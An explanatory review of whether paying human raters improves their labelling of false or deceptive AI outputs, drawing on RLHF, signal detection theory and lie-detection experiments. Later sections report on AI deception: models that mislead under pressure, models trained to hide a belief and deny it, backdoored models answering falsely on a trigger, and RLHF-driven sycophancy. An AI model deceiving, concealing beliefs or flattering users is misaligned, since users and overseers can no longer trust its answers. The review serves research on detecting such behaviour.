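# Incentives for human raters who label false or deceptive AI outputs

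## What do raters judge, and how is their accuracy measured?

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters (or annotators, labellers or evaluators), to judge what the systems write. Raters record each judgement as a label, such as "correct", "false" or "the first answer is better than the second". Some raters work through data suppliers such as Scale AI and Appen, and many are crowdworkers who take short online jobs. Developers use the labels to train new models and test finished ones, so they want the labels to be accurate. An obvious way to encourage accuracy is to pay raters more when their labels are right. Economists and psychologists had tested such incentives on other kinds of judgement for decades before chatbots existed, with mixed results.

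Most simply, a rater can judge whether an output is true. An output is false if it contains an untrue statement, whatever caused the error. A deceptive output tends to leave the reader with a false belief, which carefully selected true statements can also do. Some researchers call an output deceptive only if the system internally represents the truth or gains by misleading. Many labels concern neither falsehood nor deception. A rater who picks the friendlier of two replies, for example, is expressing a preference, which can't be factually wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates three roles: raters may extend the designers' judgement, supply independent evidence about some fact, or hold authority, as representatives of the public, over how a system should behave. Accuracy in the ordinary sense applies to the evidence role, but in practice a single label often mixes all three.

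### From a label to a trained model

The best-known use of labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, lay out the usual sequence. A rater sees a prompt and two candidate answers and picks one. The developer gathers many such picks and fits a reward model to them, a separate program that gives any answer a numerical score r. The standard formula links scores to picks:

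P(rater prefers answer 1) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

Raters split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and they pick an answer that scores one point higher than the other about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation is a simpler method that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' picks.

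No step in this sequence checks whether an answer is true. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, among the common faults of preference data. A rater who approves a fluent falsehood pushes the reward model toward scoring similar answers highly, and the reward model then scores many answers that no person will read.

The harm from rating mistakes depends on their kind, and random errors may do little. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes training game-playing agents on comparisons from human raters and from simulated raters whose error rate the researchers could set. Human raters got 5 to 10% of labels wrong. Errors at that rate had a minor effect in most games but badly hurt learning in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Video games are very different from prose, but random errors have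 no consistent bias, so more data should dilute them in either setting.

Rater errors with a common cause don't cancel out. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how such errors can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Biased comparisons produce a biased reward, and training then strengthens agreement with users if agreeing answers earn more of that reward on average. The same argument should apply to answers that are confident and false. Checking raters against one another is a weak defence, because raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, and measuring agreement can't reveal a bias they share. Agreement is modest in any case. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 76% for the raters OpenAI selected to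 help train GPT-3, and 63% for Anthropic's.

The number of wrong labels is hard to estimate. Liu and colleagues cite noise above 20% in many preference datasets. *RLTHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reward model on two public datasets and reversed every label that conflicted with the reward model's predictions, which was 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other. Language models trained on the reversed labels improved more than models trained on the originals. This suggests that cleaner labels help training, but it is only weak evidence about how many falsehoods raters miss, because the wrong labels were identified by a program and not checked by a fact-checker. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that companies don't disclose their practices and that outsiders can't measure whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions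 its raters received.

Rater errors affect testing more directly than training. A developer puts questions to a finished model, raters mark the answers, and the share they mark correct becomes the model's score. A false answer marked correct raises the score as much as a true one, so a developer who trusts the score may release the worse of two models. Testing and training also affect each other. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review an AI system's supposed readings of emissions figures in company reports. They point out that data from such reviews train the next systems, whose suggestions then go to the next reviewers.

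### What a rater can earn

Flat pay is a fixed sum, however well the rater does the job. A piece rate pays for each item finished, which by itself rewards speed. An accuracy bonus depends on the label being correct, which developers can check by mixing in gold questions, items whose answers they already know. Paying for accuracy when nobody is sure of the answer takes more elaborate formulas. A contest pays only the top few, so each rater's income depends on how well the others do. Status can be a rank on a leaderboard, an invitation to a better project or a reputation for being right, and it may lead to money later.

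Real schemes combine payment per correct answer with contests. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, describe a study by Libby and Lipe in which some participants received a flat $2. Others earned 10 cents for each correct item, and the top five people each received a $5 bonus. If the second group does better, it is unclear from this design whether the payment per item or the contest caused the improvement.

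The case for paying raters more assumes that people dislike mental effort but will supply more of it for more money, and that more effort produces better answers. Camerer and Hogarth accept this only when people already have the skills the task demands, or "cognitive capital" in their terms. When people lack the necessary knowledge, paying them more doesn't help, at least within the hour or two that an experiment lasts.

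A model of the rater that Liu and colleagues use makes the condition easy to see. On a share η of the items the rater works carefully, and on the rest the rater tosses a coin. In their version the careful rater expresses a preference. Suppose instead that exactly one of the two answers is true, and let p be the chance that a careful rater picks it. Overall accuracy is then

1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

A bonus affects η, the rater's care. If p is 0.9, raising η from 0.6 to 1 increases accuracy from 74% to 90%. If p is 0.5 because the rater cannot tell whether the output is false, the same change in η leaves accuracy at 50%. If the falsehood is plausible enough to fool careful readers more often than not, for example with p at 0.4, the extra care lowers accuracy from 44% to 40%.

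Older experiments contain something like each of these cases. Libby and Lipe's participants studied a list of 28 accounting controls. Those with incentives worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 controls, compared with 9.8 for those without. When participants only had to recognise the controls on a new list, the difference was smaller, at 16.3 compared with 15.8. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave people a formula that used students' grades to predict who had won honours and was right 70% of the time. Participants without a bonus mostly used it and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents a trial tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63% right. Across the 74 experiments that Camerer and Hogarth collected, incentives most commonly had no effect on average performance, though they often improved it on judgement tasks that respond to effort. Introducing a small incentive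 made a difference more often than increasing a small one to a large one. Camerer and Hogarth gathered the studies informally and say that readers may treat the review as an informed essay, which seems right.

Some labelling tasks require diligence and others require specialist knowledge. A bonus might well make raters more diligent when they compare a figure in a summary with the same figure in the source document. Spotting a wrong drug dose in a fluent paragraph takes knowledge that most crowdworkers don't have.

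### Hits, false alarms and suspicion

The percentage of correct labels is a poor measure of accuracy for testing whether a reward works. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, provides better measures. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain how to compute them in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, and list lie detection, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among the uses.

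Suppose a rater either flags an output as false or lets it pass. Flagging a false output is a hit, and flagging a true one is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of false outputs that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true outputs that the rater flags. The base rate is the share of all outputs in the set that are false.

The theory assumes that each output gives the rater some impression of wrongness. False outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap: some truths sound odd, and some falsehoods sound fine. The rater flags everything above a certain strength, and that cut-off is the criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups lie. Lowering the criterion brings more hits and more false alarms together, and only greater sensitivity can bring more hits with fewer false alarms. (Truth bias, the habit of judging messages true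 more often than the base rate warrants, appears in these terms as a high criterion.) The formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the rater can't tell false from true at all. A c of 0 means no leaning either way, and a negative c means a leaning towards flagging.

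Take an invented rater who labels 100 outputs, 50 of them false, first without a bonus and then with one.

| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| False outputs flagged (of 50) | 35 | 42 |
| True outputs flagged (of 50) | 15 | 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 68% |
| d′ | about 1.05 | about 1.04 |
| c | 0 | about −0.47 |

With the bonus, the rater catches seven more falsehoods but also wrongly flags nine more true outputs. The rater has become more suspicious, but no better at telling true from false. The bonus would look like a success in a study that reported only the falsehoods caught, and like a slight failure in one that reported only overall accuracy. Neither measure alone shows whether the rater's suspicion or discernment changed.

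Overall accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are false. With the same two pairs of rates but only 10 false outputs in 100, accuracy stays at 70% without the bonus and falls to about 55% with it, because raters have many more true outputs to flag by mistake. With 90 false outputs, the bonus seems to raise accuracy, to about 81%.

More suspicion may still be worth having for a developer who loses more from approving a falsehood than from rejecting a truth, and who would therefore prefer the second column. But a bonus may be an expensive way to get it. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Telling raters to flag anything doubtful might similarly do as much as the bonus did.

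Such shifts appear in real data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. On average, the models caught at least 99% of the errors, with or without an account of how carefully someone had checked the recommendation. But as that account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes how two forms of AI advice can leave human users equally accurate while changing how much evidence they require, and reports that expertise in the subject did not prevent this.

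Motivation could in principle affect either quantity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats human monitoring of AI systems as signal detection, suggests that poor motivation may stop people from noticing cues at all, which would reduce their sensitivity. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an experiment on rare targets, suggests an effect on the other quantity, since false alarms differed sharply between its three groups but d′ did not differ significantly. With about 20 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in d′.

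d′ is independent of the criterion only if both groups of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread. Researchers can test this with graded confidence ratings but not with plain yes-or-no labels. Small sets of items also make the measures coarse. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, each participant saw only two false news items. Participants caught 79.2% of false items and accepted only 47.2% of true ones, which suggests general suspicion, but the reported d′ of 0.33 is well below the 0.74 or so that the overall percentages would give. Papers also differ in how they define hits and false alarms. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* counts a true item accepted as a hit and a false item accepted as a false alarm. This convention leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative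 c there means that people are too ready to believe.

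## How does labelling an output differ from catching a liar?

A rater labels an output as false by checking a statement against the facts, whereas catching a liar requires deciding whether the speaker believes the statement. Whether the statement misleads the reader is a third question.

Suppose a shopper asks a store's chatbot whether a kettle is reliable, and it replies that 92% of owners were satisfied in a survey last March. The survey did produce that figure, but a third of these kettles break in their second year, so the reply is true but misleading. Whether it is also dishonest depends on facts that don't appear in it. If the system had looked up the failure rate, and its working notes mention leaving it out to help the sale, then the system had the correct information and conveyed something else. If it never had the failure rate, the same reply is an honest mistake.

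An output can be false and misleading because of an honest mistake. For example, a chatbot that reads an out-of-date page may promise a shopper a three-year warranty when the real one lasts two years. The chatbot isn't lying, because nothing in the system represented the correct figure.

Researchers define deception differently. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) defines it as an act meant to give someone else a belief that the deceiver considers false. The kettle reply qualifies if the omission was deliberate. So does a claim that the speaker thinks is false but that happens to be true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study of lie detectors for AI models, counts a statement as a lie only if it is false and the speaker believes it to be false, which excludes both cases. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI response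 deceptive when it systematically misleads in service of a goal other than informing the user truthfully. Raters who are given the word "deceptive" without a definition could reasonably apply any of these, so even careful raters could disagree about the kettle reply.

### How well people catch liars

In a typical lie detection experiment, volunteers tell truths and lies on camera, and other people watch the recordings and judge which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 such studies, with 24,483 judges in total. In the usual design, about 40 judges each assessed 16 strangers, who each spoke for a little under a minute. Judges decided on the spot, without a polygraph or other aid, and only about one group of judges in eight had a special incentive to succeed.

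On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. The best of the 292 groups of judges averaged 73%. Hartwig and Bond note that police officers and other supposed experts do about as poorly as everyone else.

The gap between 47% accuracy on lies and 61% on truths reflects truth bias. Judges called about 56% of the messages true, although in most studies only half were. If lies are the items to flag, the judges' hit rate was 47% and their false-alarm rate was 39%. Their average d′ was 0.24, so they could barely tell lies from truths, and c works out at roughly 0.17, a mild bias towards belief.

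Truth bias is not the main reason for the poor results, since Bond and DePaulo calculate that judges with the same d′ and no bias would have been right at most 54.8% of the time. The studies differed most in how suspicious their judges were, and groups that caught more lies also tended to misjudge more truths. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people hesitate to call a statement a lie because that implies the speaker is a liar, which is a serious accusation. Truth bias may be sensible outside the laboratory, where most people tell the truth most of the time, as Junger, Koning and colleagues (2023) point out in *In their own words*.

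Judges do badly partly because liars show few clear signs of lying. Hartwig and Bond describe an earlier review of 158 possible signs, including eye contact and smiling. Most had no connection with lying, and the rest were generally weak. Signs are more useful in combination. Hartwig and Bond gathered 144 samples in which researchers had used a statistical formula to predict lies from two or more signs, and the formulas were right nearly 70% of the time. Their accuracy hardly changed with the speaker's motivation or emotion, which counts against the common objection that laboratory lies are too trivial to produce detectable signs. However, researchers fit these formulas to messages they already know to be true or false, an advantage no human judge has.

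### Facts instead of demeanour

People rarely discover lies in daily life by watching the liar. Junger and colleagues describe a survey in which Park and colleagues asked people to recall a lie they had been told and how they found out. The most common ways were information from other people (32%) and physical evidence (18%), and another 8% of the lies came out through unprompted confessions. Only about 15% were discovered as they were told, and about 40% took more than a week. A laboratory judge has to answer within seconds and can't ask anyone, so can't use the methods that usually work.

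Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, tested how learning about a speaker's circumstances affects judges. They first had 32 students watch a clock for 15 minutes, a task that other students had found boring. Each student then had to describe a favourite or least favourite school course to an assistant. An instructor told half of them that they could leave immediately if they lied about their feelings towards the course, but would have to watch the clock for another 15 minutes if they were honest. The other half had the same incentive to tell the truth. All 32 did what the incentive favoured.

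In the first experiment, 61 judges watched the instructor speak to each student, then watched the student's description, and were right 99% of the time. They might have scored so high because the students were bad liars, so a second experiment showed new judges the instructions and the descriptions separately. These judges were right 58% of the time from the descriptions alone, which is close to the usual result, and 97% of the time from the instructions alone.

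The third experiment removed the sound from the descriptions. Judges who saw only the silent footage were right 51% of the time, little better than chance, while those who saw only the instructions were again right 97% of the time. But judges who saw the instructions and then the silent footage of the same student were right only 76% of the time. They called 29% of the truth-tellers liars and believed 18% of the liars. Bond and colleagues conclude that people trust body language so much that they let it override a nearly perfect clue.

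Accuracy may also have dropped without the sound because judges could no longer compare what the student said with the instructions. The instructions revealed whether the course was a favourite as well as what the student stood to gain, so a judge who heard a student praise her least favourite course could catch the lie without thinking about motives. If so, some of the 99% came from ordinary fact-checking.

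Bond and colleagues acknowledge that their result has limits, because incentives that everyone obeys are rare and judges often don't know what a speaker stands to gain. Even a known motive may be uninformative. A murder defendant wants the jury to believe his denial whether or not he did it, so the jury can't use his motive to tell whether the denial is true.

People also neglect other useful background facts. Bond and colleagues describe an experiment by Schul and colleagues, who told judges that at most a third of the events they would assess were deceptive. Judges could have scored at least 67% by calling everything true, but they scored less than 60%, apparently because they preferred to assess each case on its own.

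Specific knowledge may help more than general suspicion. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands about fraud, including 958 who had encountered an attempt and escaped it. Of that group, 69% said they had recognised the fraud because they knew about frauds of that kind, and 26% mentioned distrust. People who relied on knowledge were less likely to have fallen victim than people who didn't, whereas those who relied on distrust were more likely to. These are recollections, so they can't show that knowledge protected people.

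### The two tasks side by side

The standard lie-detection experiment and the work of an AI rater differ in almost every respect that could affect accuracy.

| | Judge in a lie-detection experiment | Rater of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the speaker believe this? | Usually, is this true? |
| Evidence | A stranger's face, voice and words | Text, sometimes with sources or the model's reasoning |
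| Time | One viewing, typically under a minute | Can reread, within limits set by pay and deadlines |
| Search tools | None | Often possible, if the project allows it |
| Base rate | Usually half lies | Varies with the model and subject, and often unknown |
| Feedback | The experimenter knows every answer | Possible on gold questions, otherwise scarce |
| A wrong accusation | Brands an honest person a liar | Penalises a true answer |

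Search tools probably make the biggest difference. A rater who can look up a claim works more like the people in Park's survey than like a laboratory judge, so 54% poorly predicts how accurately raters check facts. It may better predict the accuracy of a rater who doesn't know the subject, can't check the claim, and must judge by how the answer reads.

Flags from raters that weak would be nearly useless when few outputs are false. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were false, raters with the hit and false-alarm rates of Bond and DePaulo's judges would flag about 24 of the false outputs and about 370 of the true ones, so only 6% of their flags would be right. A developer trying to correct the flagged outputs would spend nearly all of the effort on true ones.

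Feedback could in principle make raters better over time than people trying to catch liars. According to Bond and DePaulo, the psychologist Paul Ekman thinks people miss lies partly because they get inadequate feedback. Someone who never finds out that a friend lied can't learn from the mistake. Developers can tell raters immediately how they did on gold questions. But this feedback may only help raters catch errors like those in the gold questions, and developers can write gold questions only about errors that somebody has already noticed.

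Raters are probably also less reluctant to flag a chatbot's answer than to accuse a person of lying, since flagging the answer harms no one's reputation. That would weaken one proposed cause of truth bias, but raters may have other reasons to accept an AI output, such as its fluency or the effort of checking it.

A rater of AI text has no face, voice or posture to read, but this matters little. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges who read transcripts distinguished lies from truths about as well as judges who had both sound and picture, and judges who watched silent video did worst. Text can still contain clues such as contradictions, missing details and references that don't exist. The rater can often verify these clues, which isn't possible with body language.

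A language model has no tedious task to escape, but its instructions can give it a similar reason to deceive. Asad and colleagues gave three models 100 scenarios, each with an ethical choice between two options. A monitoring program flagged at most 1% of any model's responses as deceptive under neutral instructions, but between 64% and 100% when the instructions demanded a factually incorrect answer. A rater who saw the instructions could therefore predict most of the program's labels without reading any responses, much as Bond and colleagues' judges could from the instructor's speech.

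Other sources of pressure are less visible. On a different set of scenarios, which involved conflicting goals and outside pressure, the program flagged between 11% and 57% of responses even though the instructions were neutral. The pressure came from the situation each scenario described, and a rater who knew about it still could not tell from this which responses it had affected. Knowing about the training helps even less, because RLHF favours convincing answers whether they are true or false. Similarly, a juror can't judge whether a defendant is lying just from knowing that the defendant wants to go free.

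### Labelling deception without judging intent

Developers may still want labels for deception, because a check for false statements would not flag the kettle reply. Asad and colleagues gave 22 student volunteers two tutorials and then asked them to label AI responses. The volunteers labelled 231 responses as deceptive or non-deceptive, excluding those they marked as unclear. For each response, they saw the prompt, the answer and the reasoning trace, which is the working that the model writes before it answers and that ordinary users would not see.

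The researchers told raters to judge the impression a response would leave on the reader. A response was deceptive if that impression would be misleading or incorrect, even if each statement was technically true. False or unsupported claims, important omissions and one-sided presentation could all create such an impression. A response could be incorrect or harmful without being deceptive. The researchers also told raters not to infer anything about intent, and to use the reasoning trace to find omissions and inconsistencies without treating it as a definitive record of the model's behaviour.

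This task differs from both fact-checking and lie detection. Raters had to ignore outside knowledge, so they could miss a plain falsehood if neither the prompt nor the reasoning revealed it. The rules also left some room for considering intent, since the signs of deception listed on the rating screen included reasoning that conflicts with the impression the answer gives. A rater who reads a plan to hide a defect, and then an answer that omits the defect, will find it hard to ignore intent.

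Asad and colleagues used the labels to test their monitoring program, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano model. The program followed a stricter rule, flagging a response only when it found evidence that the response was deliberately misleading. Even so, it flagged 88.9% of the responses that most raters had called deceptive, and 94.4% of its flags matched the raters' majority label. The F1 score, which combines these two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.916 for deceptive responses and 0.832 for non-deceptive ones.

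Judging from these figures, raters called about two-thirds of the responses deceptive. A program that flagged everything would have agreed with them about 68% of the time, while the actual program agreed about 89% of the time. That is good agreement, but the comparison leaves out the unclear cases, which are presumably the hardest. It also measures how well the program matched the majority of raters, not how often individual raters agreed with one another.

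Other AI models agreed with the program less closely. Three of them applied its rule to 600 responses and matched its labels on 69.5% to 81.7%. Asad and colleagues point out that this agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because the responses have no independently established label. Without an answer key for deception, a bonus meant to pay raters for accuracy would in practice reward them for agreeing with the majority, an expert or a program.

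Raters also scored how confident each response sounded, on a ten-point scale. The responses they labelled deceptive averaged 7.44 and the others averaged 7.85, so a confident tone was hardly a clue. In a separate test, readers compared pairs of deceptive responses and picked the one more likely to influence them. In 37 of the 47 comparisons that weren't ties, they chose the response that the model had rated as easier to defend. The responses differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that confidence caused the preference, but it suggests that readers can't rely on a persuasive falsehood to sound suspicious.

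### What a model believes

Suppose an engineer trains a model to say that the sky is green. Under Cooney and colleagues' definition, the model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. But training may have changed the belief too, or taught the model to produce the sentence by reflex, with no belief behind it. A rater would be right to label the statement "false" in all three cases. Deciding whether it is a lie requires evidence about the model beyond the statement itself.

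The problem affects research as well as rating. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of models that are definitely lying, so they often train models to conceal something. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. When a detector finds no lie in one of these models, it may have missed the lie, or the model may not have been lying.

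Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify, because the models mentioned the beliefs in their reasoning and acted on them in unrelated tasks. They trained one model to believe that its user was female and to deny knowing this. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, the model used feminine word forms and explained in its reasoning that it did so because of the user's gender. When the user asked directly whether it thought they were male or female, the model replied that it had no information. The translation is evidence of a belief that contradicts the denial, but a rater who saw only the denial could not discover that belief.

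The researchers then tried four detectors. Two examined the model's internal activity, one used the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers to follow-up questions, and one was a language model that read the model's reasoning. They scored each detector by averaging its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.5. When comparable models lied because a prompt told them to, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the specially trained models, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The detector that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had selected models that revealed their beliefs in their reasoning.

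Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this method. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore build test sets only from lies that some method can expose, and the results may not carry over to a model that hides its beliefs better.

An alternative is to ask the model whether its answer is true, but this can fail. Asad and colleagues had models estimate how likely their own answers were to be true, and the estimates were usually low for deceptive answers. But they also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger. Two of these models, triggered by a female name, rated their false answers 84% and 87% likely to be true on average, and their estimates were almost useless for detecting the errors.

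A developer can check the label "false" against an encyclopaedia before paying a rater a bonus for it. Checking the label "lie" would require evidence about the model's beliefs, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't provide that evidence with high confidence.

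## Does wanting to catch a liar make people better at it?

Researchers who study human liars have an easier task because they know which statements are lies and can pay observers for correct labels. Only a few experiments have compared more and less motivated observers, and in two of them the more motivated observers did worse.

### Two experiments in which motivation hurt

Porter, McCabe and colleagues (2007), in *Genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration … or is it?*, randomly assigned 151 participants to high or low motivation. Each participant watched videos of 12 people describing a personal experience and judged whether each person was lying. Some participants received accurate feedback on their judgements, some received false feedback and the rest received none. According to *Detecting deception* (2007), a Dalhousie University news article about the experiment, the participants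 were undergraduates and the speakers described highly stressful experiences, half of them invented.

Highly motivated observers were right 46% of the time, compared with 60% for the others, yet they were more confident. They were worse at telling lies from truths, with fewer hits and more false alarms. A change of criterion alone can't explain this, because it would have moved both rates in the same direction. For an unbiased observer, 60% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, and 46% to about −0.2, slightly worse than guessing.

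To motivate students, the researchers offered them money and told them that only a few people are especially good at catching liars. The students may have wanted the money, wanted to prove they were among those few, or become anxious. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, so it doesn't show that pay alone does harm.

Feedback reduced the harm even when it was false, so the benefit can't have come from learning how liars behave. Michael Woodworth, one of the researchers, told Dalhousie University that overconfident observers spent less time reflecting on their decisions, and that any feedback made people reflect. Porter and colleagues suggest that professionals who try to detect deception should regularly discuss their judgements with colleagues. This is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it, and colleagues who share a suspicion could just as well strengthen it.

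The gap of 14 percentage points amounts to fewer than two of the 12 videos. If each motivation group had about 75 students, chance differences between students are unlikely to have produced it. The choice of speakers is a bigger worry. If motivated observers rely more on signs of nervousness, and the honest speakers in this set happened to be the nervous ones, the same observers might beat the others on a different set. The 60% score is also well above the usual 54%, so the less motivated students may have done unusually well on these particular speakers. A repeat with new videos could settle this, but nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

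The closest thing to supporting evidence is an older study, *Detecting Deception and Judge's Involvement* (2000). Forrest and Feldman showed videos of honest and dishonest statements to 66 people, some highly involved in the task and others relatively uninvolved. The uninvolved observers were more accurate. The researchers had predicted this because they assumed that involved people listen to the words while uninvolved people watch the speaker's behaviour, which the researchers considered more revealing. Later reviewers describe the involvement as an appeal to the ego, so an incentive other than money may be enough to reduce accuracy. The sample was small, so the result needs support from larger experiments.

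Psychologists usually apply the term "motivation impairment" to liars, not observers. The idea is that people who badly want to deceive control their faces and bodies less well, and so give themselves away. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* calls the evidence inconsistent, and cites a meta-analysis in which highly motivated lies were neither easier nor harder to detect than others. This research is about liars' motivation, so it doesn't show how motivation affects observers.

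### Larger and later experiments

*Motivation and interpersonal sensitivity* (Hall, Blanch and colleagues, 2009) reports 11 experiments that tested how well 1,369 undergraduates read other people. One task was to identify a woman's feelings from two-second clips with the words masked, and another was to judge which of two people in a photograph had the higher status. Only one test included deception, which was one of five subjects covered by its 15 questions.

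The researchers tried several ways to raise motivation. In one experiment, students could win $15, $30 or $50 for passing successively higher scores. In two others, the top 10% won $50 each and the best student won $100. The researchers also appealed to students' egos by telling them that skill in judging people is linked to general intelligence. They told other students in advance that a test was coming, or asked them to remember as much as possible.

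The table gives the average effects as d, the difference between the motivated and control groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Method of motivation | Tests involving nonverbal cues | Recall of spoken words |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.00 | Not tested |
| Appeal to the ego | −0.02 | Not tested |
| Warning of a test | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Urging to try hard | 0.16 | 0.44 |
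| All four methods | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Only the 0.44 and the 0.32 were statistically significant. Money and appeals to the ego did nothing measurable for reading nonverbal behaviour, but neither did they cause anything like the damage that Porter and colleagues found. (Hall and colleagues also tried telling students that the skill was typical of men or of women, which had no reliable effect overall.)

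The gain in recalling words was modest. In one experiment, students urged to try hard recalled 12% of what a man had said in an interview, compared with 10% for the others. The contrast between words and behaviour is also weaker than it looks in the bottom row. Only the four experiments with a warning or encouragement tested both kinds of recall, and their average effect on nonverbal recall was about 0.14, not 0.02. None of the four used money, so they don't show that a bonus helps people remember words.

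Hall and colleagues describe an experiment by Klein and Hodges in which money made people better at guessing what someone on video had been thinking, a task that depends mainly on the person's words. In five studies that used nonverbal cues instead, money had no significant effect. Hall and colleagues count the 2007 experiment as a sixth study of money and the only one in which it reduced accuracy, although its participants also heard the message about rare talent.

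These null results have limits. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that larger prizes might have worked, that the students may already have been trying hard, or that motivation may have helped some students and hindered others. Reading emotions and remembering faces are also different tasks from catching a liar.

Shuster, Inzelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Lie to my face*, paid people for catching actual lies. Two people sat facing each other. One heard the Hebrew word for either "line" or "tree" through an earphone, then said that word or the other one, and the partner judged whether it was a lie. Each participant played each role about 80 times without pay and then 80 times with it. In the paid rounds, the partner earned 0.8 shekels, about 24 US cents, for each correct judgement.

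The 40 people in the analysis caught 50.4% of the lies without pay and 46.8% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. Shuster and colleagues suggest that detecting lies isn't just a matter of motivation, which may be true, but their design is weak evidence for it. The unpaid rounds always came first, so boredom or tiredness could have hidden a benefit from pay. Speakers also began earning money for misleading their partners when observers began earning it for accuracy. The percentages count only lies caught, with no matching figure for truths that observers wrongly doubted, so they can't show whether pay changed how well observers told lies from truths or how readily they called a statement a lie.

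Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) are more hopeful in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* They argue that people react to lies nonconsciously, and that accuracy improves when missing a lie carries serious risks or when people worry less about the consequences of an accusation. The null results can't refute this, because small laboratory prizes don't create a serious risk. But the article is theoretical, and paying each rater a few cents or even $50 wouldn't create such a risk either.

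### Paid observers without an unpaid comparison

Other researchers paid every observer, so their results show how accurate paid people are, but not how much the pay affected accuracy. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,040 judges online for *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. Each judge read one short statement about somebody's weekend plans and earned £0.50 for correctly calling it true or false. The judges knew half the statements were lies.

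One group of 510 judges, working without help from an algorithm, were right 46.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from guessing. They called only 19% of the statements lies. The published percentages imply that they caught about 16% of the lies and wrongly accused about 23% of the honest authors. In signal detection terms, d′ was about −0.26 and c was about 0.9, a very strong bias towards believing the statements.

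The payment gave the judges little reason to change that leaning. When exactly half of the statements are lies, a judge who can't tell which ones are lies earns the same on average by accusing everyone, no one or every second author. The judges also knew that an author was certain of a bonus only if the judge didn't accuse them. A judge who had no idea whether a statement was true could therefore guarantee its author a bonus without expecting to earn any less.

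In *How private is private information?*, Belot and van de Ven (2016) had 310 students in Amsterdam play buyers and sellers face to face. The seller drew a red or a black card and earned €20 if the buyer chose red, and the buyer earned €20 for choosing the card's real colour. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen round. Buyers followed a recommendation about 12 percentage points more often when doing so was in their interest. If honest and dishonest recommendations were equally common, buyers would be right 56% of the time. Giving buyers another 90 seconds to question the seller did not clearly improve their judgments.

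These paid observers' results fall both above and below the 54% average from experiments in which most observers had no special incentive. The tasks differ so much that this comparison could hide a real effect of pay in either direction, but it does make a large and general benefit unlikely.

### Why trying harder may not help

Forrest and Feldman explained their result by saying that motivated people listen to the words when they should be watching the speaker. Most other evidence suggests that the words are the better guide, including the poor results from silent video in Bond and DePaulo's review. *Rich and Easy to Deceive?* (2024), a preprint about 163 German students judging video statements, found that those who relied more on the content were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.16. It also describes an earlier experiment in which participants believed the speaker less when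 a film contained supposed signs of deception, but only if they had learned that taking part was important for science.

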